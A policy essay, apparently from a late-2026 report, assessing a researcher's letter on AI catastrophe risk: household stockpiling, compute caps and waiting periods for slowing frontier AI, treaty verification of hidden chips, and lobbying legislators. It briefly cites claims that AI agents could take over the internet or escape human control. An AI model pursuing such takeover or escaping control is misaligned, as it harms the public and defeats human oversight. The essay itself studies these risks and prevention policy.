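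By early December, the habit had spread beyond AI specialists. In The Straits Times' *Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash* (2026), the personal finance writer Claer Barrett describes one friend who has bought a generator and another who keeps water and tinned food in her shed. Barrett hasn't fully taken up "the 'prepper' mentality", but after that week's encryption warnings, she argues that people need a backup for digital banking as well as spare bank accounts. A second account helps if one bank goes down, and cash helps even if the whole payment network does. Neither would protect savings if attackers could break the encryption that banks share, a case Barrett finds "too terrifying to imagine".

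The companies that build the most capable systems are planning too. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Are Planning For 'The Day After.'* (2026) reported in October that both were preparing for a major crisis caused by AI. Such plans show that informed people take the possibility seriously, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is, because people also prepare for disasters they don't expect.

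### Whether it is worth doing

The supplies are a form of insurance, and a simple comparison shows when insurance is worth buying. It pays if

p × B > C

where p is the chance in a given year of a failure long enough to need the supplies, B is what they would then be worth to the household, and C is their yearly cost. Suppose a family loses $50 a year through spoiled food, old batteries and interest it could have earned on the cash. Suppose also that it would gladly pay $2,000 to have the supplies during a serious failure. The supplies are then worth having if the chance of one is above 2.5 per cent a year.

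A family in a region with hurricanes, floods or earthquakes could reach that figure even if it expects nothing bad from AI. If half of Jurkovic's 5 to 20 per cent estimate for 2027 is for temporary disruption, the chance from AI alone would be 2.5 to 10 per cent. Both dollar figures are assumptions, but the conclusion is fairly robust because the cost is so low.

The first three days of supplies bring most of the benefit, since most power cuts and water failures are short. The case for storing them hardly depends on AI. The case for the other eleven days' supplies depends more on local hazards and on a person's estimate of the chance of a widespread, lasting failure. Someone who thinks such a failure very unlikely, lives in a small flat and has reliable services could sensibly stop at three days.

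One objection is that such advice spreads alarm. The European Commission faced the same worry in 2025 and was keen not to seem alarmist (Fortune, 2025). Realfonzo (2025), in *Everyone should have 72 hours worth of 'war supplies', EU warns citizens*, quotes it as saying the aim was to give people "peace of mind". Jurkovic's advice is less reassuring because he also gives roughly even odds of catastrophe. Frightened people may all buy at once and empty the shops, which hurts those who come later. They can avoid this by adding a few items to each weekly shop. The old pandemic checklist also told readers they could build up their stock over time.

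Cost is a stronger objection, because a family that can't afford this week's food can't afford to store another two weeks' worth. On the day Jurkovic posted his letter, IANS's *For Americans in food lines, a Thanksgiving lifeline* (2026) described cars queuing for several blocks outside a charity in Jackson, Mississippi, where demand at the food pantry had risen 30 per cent in a year. In Detroit, a soup kitchen with 500 turkey meal kits closed a mile-long queue because it was about to run out. Two days later, the writer Alissa Quart argued in *Thanksgiving in a Cost of Living Crisis* (2026) that the country's affordability crisis had been impossible to ignore that Thanksgiving.

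FEMA suggests that people without enough spare money save in smaller steps. But at $5 a week, saving the $250 for food would take nearly a year, and much of 2027 would be over. Storing tap water in clean food-grade bottles is the only large part of the advice that almost anyone with space can afford. People who can't afford the rest will need public help. Euronews' *Europe wants households ready for crises. What if you can't prepare?* (2026) raises the same problem with Europe's much smaller three-day kit. A panel of 150 randomly chosen EU citizens included support for financially vulnerable groups in its 20 recommendations, which are listed in the European Commission's *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU* (2026).

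Mass cash withdrawals could also do harm, depending on their size and timing. If all of the roughly 132 million American households took out $300, the total would be about $40 billion, less than 2 per cent of the dollar notes in circulation. Banks could easily supply that over several months, but if everyone tried to withdraw it on the same afternoon, cash machines would run out, and the sight of empty machines might prompt further withdrawals. Akila's version of the advice, two weeks of normal spending per household, would take about ten times as much. The Dutch and Swedish central banks recommend modest sums even though they would have to deal with a bank run in their countries, which is good evidence that such sums are safe.

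The last worry is that stockpiling distracts from prevention. A family can buy most of the list in an afternoon, and Jurkovic also asks his readers to contact their politicians. But people who have stocked up may feel they have dealt with the problem, and governments may find it easier to hand out leaflets than to protect power stations. The supplies can make a short failure less harmful, but they don't lower the chance of an attack, an epidemic or a takeover. Readers who accept Jurkovic's probabilities therefore have a stronger reason to contact their politicians than to buy supplies.

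## The international slowdown the letter asks for

Jurkovic sees a 50% chance of catastrophe without a deliberate slowdown, so the strict international rules he asks for are his main remedy. Faisal and the other reporters say almost nothing specific about what he thinks the rules should contain or how long they should last.

Jurkovic also asks for more people to work on AI safety, and a slowdown would make their work more useful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. An engineer who moves into AI safety in January 2027 might need a year to become useful, and by then Jurkovic's earliest date for superhuman AI would have passed.

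### What would count as substantial

Governments can slow AI development by limiting what goes into it. The main proposals cover four things.

- **The size of training runs.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the banned amount.
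- **Computing power for research.** Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have auditors check how AI companies use their chips, and cap the share spent on making AI more capable at 15 per cent.
- **AI's own work on AI.** In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones.
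- **Research methods.** Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods get more out of the same chips.

Lifland, Larsen and Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, which has estimated how long several of these measures would delay milestones in AI development. The milestones differ slightly between estimates, ranging from AI that can fully automate AI research to the runaway that might follow.

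| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model's main training run | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months |
| A 15 per cent cap on research computing from January 2027 | About a year |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) leads with the postponed training run. The postponement gains the least time because Anthropic's researchers continue their experiments in the meantime.

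The cap is much stronger. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on making AI more capable. Under the rough formula for research speed used earlier, with the same amount of labour, a cut to 15 per cent would give

(15 / 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

Research would go about half as fast. If Anthropic divides its chips similarly, the cap would roughly cancel the doubling that METR measured.

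Jurkovic's deadline was 49 months away when he wrote, so a delay of two months would hardly change the odds. A year seems a reasonable minimum for a "substantial" delay. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover, and would use it to put longer-lasting rules in place.

### Who would have to sign

The draft treaty starts with the United States and China, which do most frontier development. They would form an executive council that could admit other countries later, and each government would bind its own companies by law. If only these two countries joined, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join.

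Countries that make chips, or the machines for making them, have unusual influence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes using this influence. Countries that joined would get technical help from an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, while export controls would limit other countries' access to advanced chips if they refused. Scher and colleagues add sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, "disruption" of a refuser's AI development, which could presumably include sabotage.

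Such penalties could work against a small country that needs foreign chips, but they would not force China or the United States to comply, since sabotaging a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. An agreement between the two countries would last only while each government believed that racing endangered it more than stopping would.

### Checking that countries comply

Inspectors would have to monitor the chips they know about, track new ones from the factory, and find any that a country has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first of these tasks to become impossible as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips.

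Some arithmetic shows how hard it already is. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in training, and roughly half that in practice. With n chips, reaching the draft treaty's limit takes

10²⁴ / (n × 5 × 10¹⁴) seconds

The draft allows at most 16 such chips outside monitored sites, and 16 would need about four years to do what a hidden site with 1,000 chips could do in 23 days. Satellites reliably spot only sites with about 10,000 chips or more, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so they might well miss a smaller site where a country was breaking the rule.

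Sales records help to account for AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming the owners. Just 1 per cent of the world total would fill about 200 hidden sites of 1,000 chips each. However, if inspectors tracked all new chips, they would need to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began. The old chips would gradually wear out and become obsolete.

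Banning research is harder to enforce, because inspectors can't detect a new idea by the space or electricity it uses. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published work on such checks could also help evaders. Inspectors could therefore probably catch a large, sustained violation but not every small one. That would be enough for a slowdown, which is meant to gain time, but not for a permanent ban.

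### What others asked for in 2026

All but the last of these documents came out before Jurkovic's letter.

- In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.
- On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of three AI companies, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, urging them to pause. Obeidallah (2026), in *If you don’t think AI can wipe out humanity*, quotes his demand: "Stop building machines that humans cannot control."
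- In September, a United Nations scientific panel published its brief on AI getting out of human control. The UN set up the panel to inform governments without prescribing policy.
- In the same month, Amodei proposed three steps in his first essay: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.
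- In October, 420 scientists from more than thirty countries called for an international body to set common standards, supervise AI systems and record every failure of control, according to CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among them, Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports.
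- On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for US law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

Only Sanders asked for a pause, and the companies he asked were free to refuse. The employees wanted the means to slow down later if necessary. The body the scientists proposed could eventually carry out the inspections a slowdown needs, but setting standards and keeping records would not itself slow AI development. Jurkovic goes further than most of them by asking for international rules that reduce the pace.

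Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If China still refused a deal, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

"Pacing" has become a popular word partly because people can mean different things by it. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows how it would work. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, OpenAI has since offered one possible measure, which is how well its models predict text before the company trains them for particular uses. A shared measure would help governments see how fast companies were moving, but governments would still have to agree on a limit.

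### The international timetable

Faisal reports that the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, just over five months after the letter. By then, less than eight months will remain of the year in which Jurkovic thinks AI could surpass the smartest people, and about 44 months will remain before his 2030 deadline. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and the meeting falls within that period.

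The Dialogue lets governments exchange views but can't impose rules. Treaties can take years to come into force even after negotiators have finished. Countries began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. At that speed, an AI treaty that opened for signature at the end of the Dialogue would take effect in August 2031, after Jurkovic's deadline.

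Governments have sometimes moved much faster. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators completed a nuclear test ban in under two weeks, and it took effect that October. They had already argued about a ban for years, and they left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A quick AI agreement would probably have to be just as limited and cover only the largest data centres, which each side can already see.

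Direct talks between Washington and Beijing are therefore more promising than the UN meeting. Amodei notes in his second essay that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not impose any limits, but officials who exchange reports about accidents may find it easier to discuss limits. International rules could plausibly take effect before the end of 2030, but are unlikely to in 2027 unless a serious incident changes governments' minds.

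### Objections and replies

Many opponents of a slowdown fear that China would overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or "distil" (train a cheaper model on a better one's answers). This would hold only while Chinese companies are behind, and the gap would still shrink. The United States could slow down alone for a few months without losing its lead, but a longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

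A slowdown can't undo the release of downloadable models, since nobody can recall the copies people already have. The draft treaty would still let people run such models on a few chips. It would stop developers from training and releasing much stronger ones, but it would do little about a criminal who already has a model good enough to help with a weapon. Against that danger, a slowdown would help mainly by giving defenders more time, for instance to improve the screening of DNA orders.

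A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would eventually prevent many of those deaths, a year's delay could lead to millions of additional deaths. But lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average, more than all the deaths in a year. Someone who thinks a one-year slowdown would lower that chance by only a hundredth of a point, saving about 800,000 lives on average, could reasonably oppose it. People would also lose less than a full year of AI's benefits, because companies could use the chips they took from research to serve customers.

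Leicht thinks a complete pause would be a blunder if development later resumed from a worse position. For example, companies might keep buying chips during the pause and then advance suddenly when it ended. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on chip production, which would reduce this danger.

Critics also worry about who would gain power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to set the pace, is winning the race. The White House agreement that six AI companies signed on 29 September is an example of what worries him. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns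 day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Binding law would answer Karpf's objection, but it would give officials more power. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. Inspectors who question researchers about their ideas could easily become political police. A cap on computing power is less intrusive than a ban on research, so governments have good reason to try the cap first.

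### What a letter to a representative can do

Readers in the United States would be writing at a good time. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have also had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

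The president negotiates treaties and two thirds of the Senate must approve them, so members of the House have no vote on a treaty for an international slowdown. They can still vote on rules for American companies and funding for inspectors, and they can question officials in public.

One letter will almost never change a vote. A House member represents about 760,000 people, and staff usually record messages by subject and report the totals. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, staff said that a personal message carries more weight than a form letter, particularly if the member is undecided. It helps to ask for something the member can actually do, such as to:

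- support a law that makes AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their computing power, which Larsen and Dean think would help nearly every kind of slowdown
- support a waiting period before companies use new models for AI research, and ask for one longer than 90 days
- ask the administration whether it will discuss limits with China, and what its delegation will propose in New York in May
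- say how they will vote on the chip-control measures proposed for the annual defence bill, three of which Amodei supports, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*

People writing to their representatives should make clear that their concern is the pace of AI. Representatives already hear a lot about data centres, which 70 per cent of voters oppose having nearby, according to a Fox News poll that Obeidallah cites. A representative could satisfy those voters by getting a data centre moved to another state, where the company would train the same model.

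Readers elsewhere can write to their politicians too. Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese politicians have more influence than most, because an agreement would depend on companies in their countries.

Letters can also matter before a majority supports a slowdown. Leicht expects governments to try to control the pace eventually, once rapid progress or repeated incidents frighten them, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. A member who has already had to answer specific questions from constituents is more likely to have looked at the alternatives by then.
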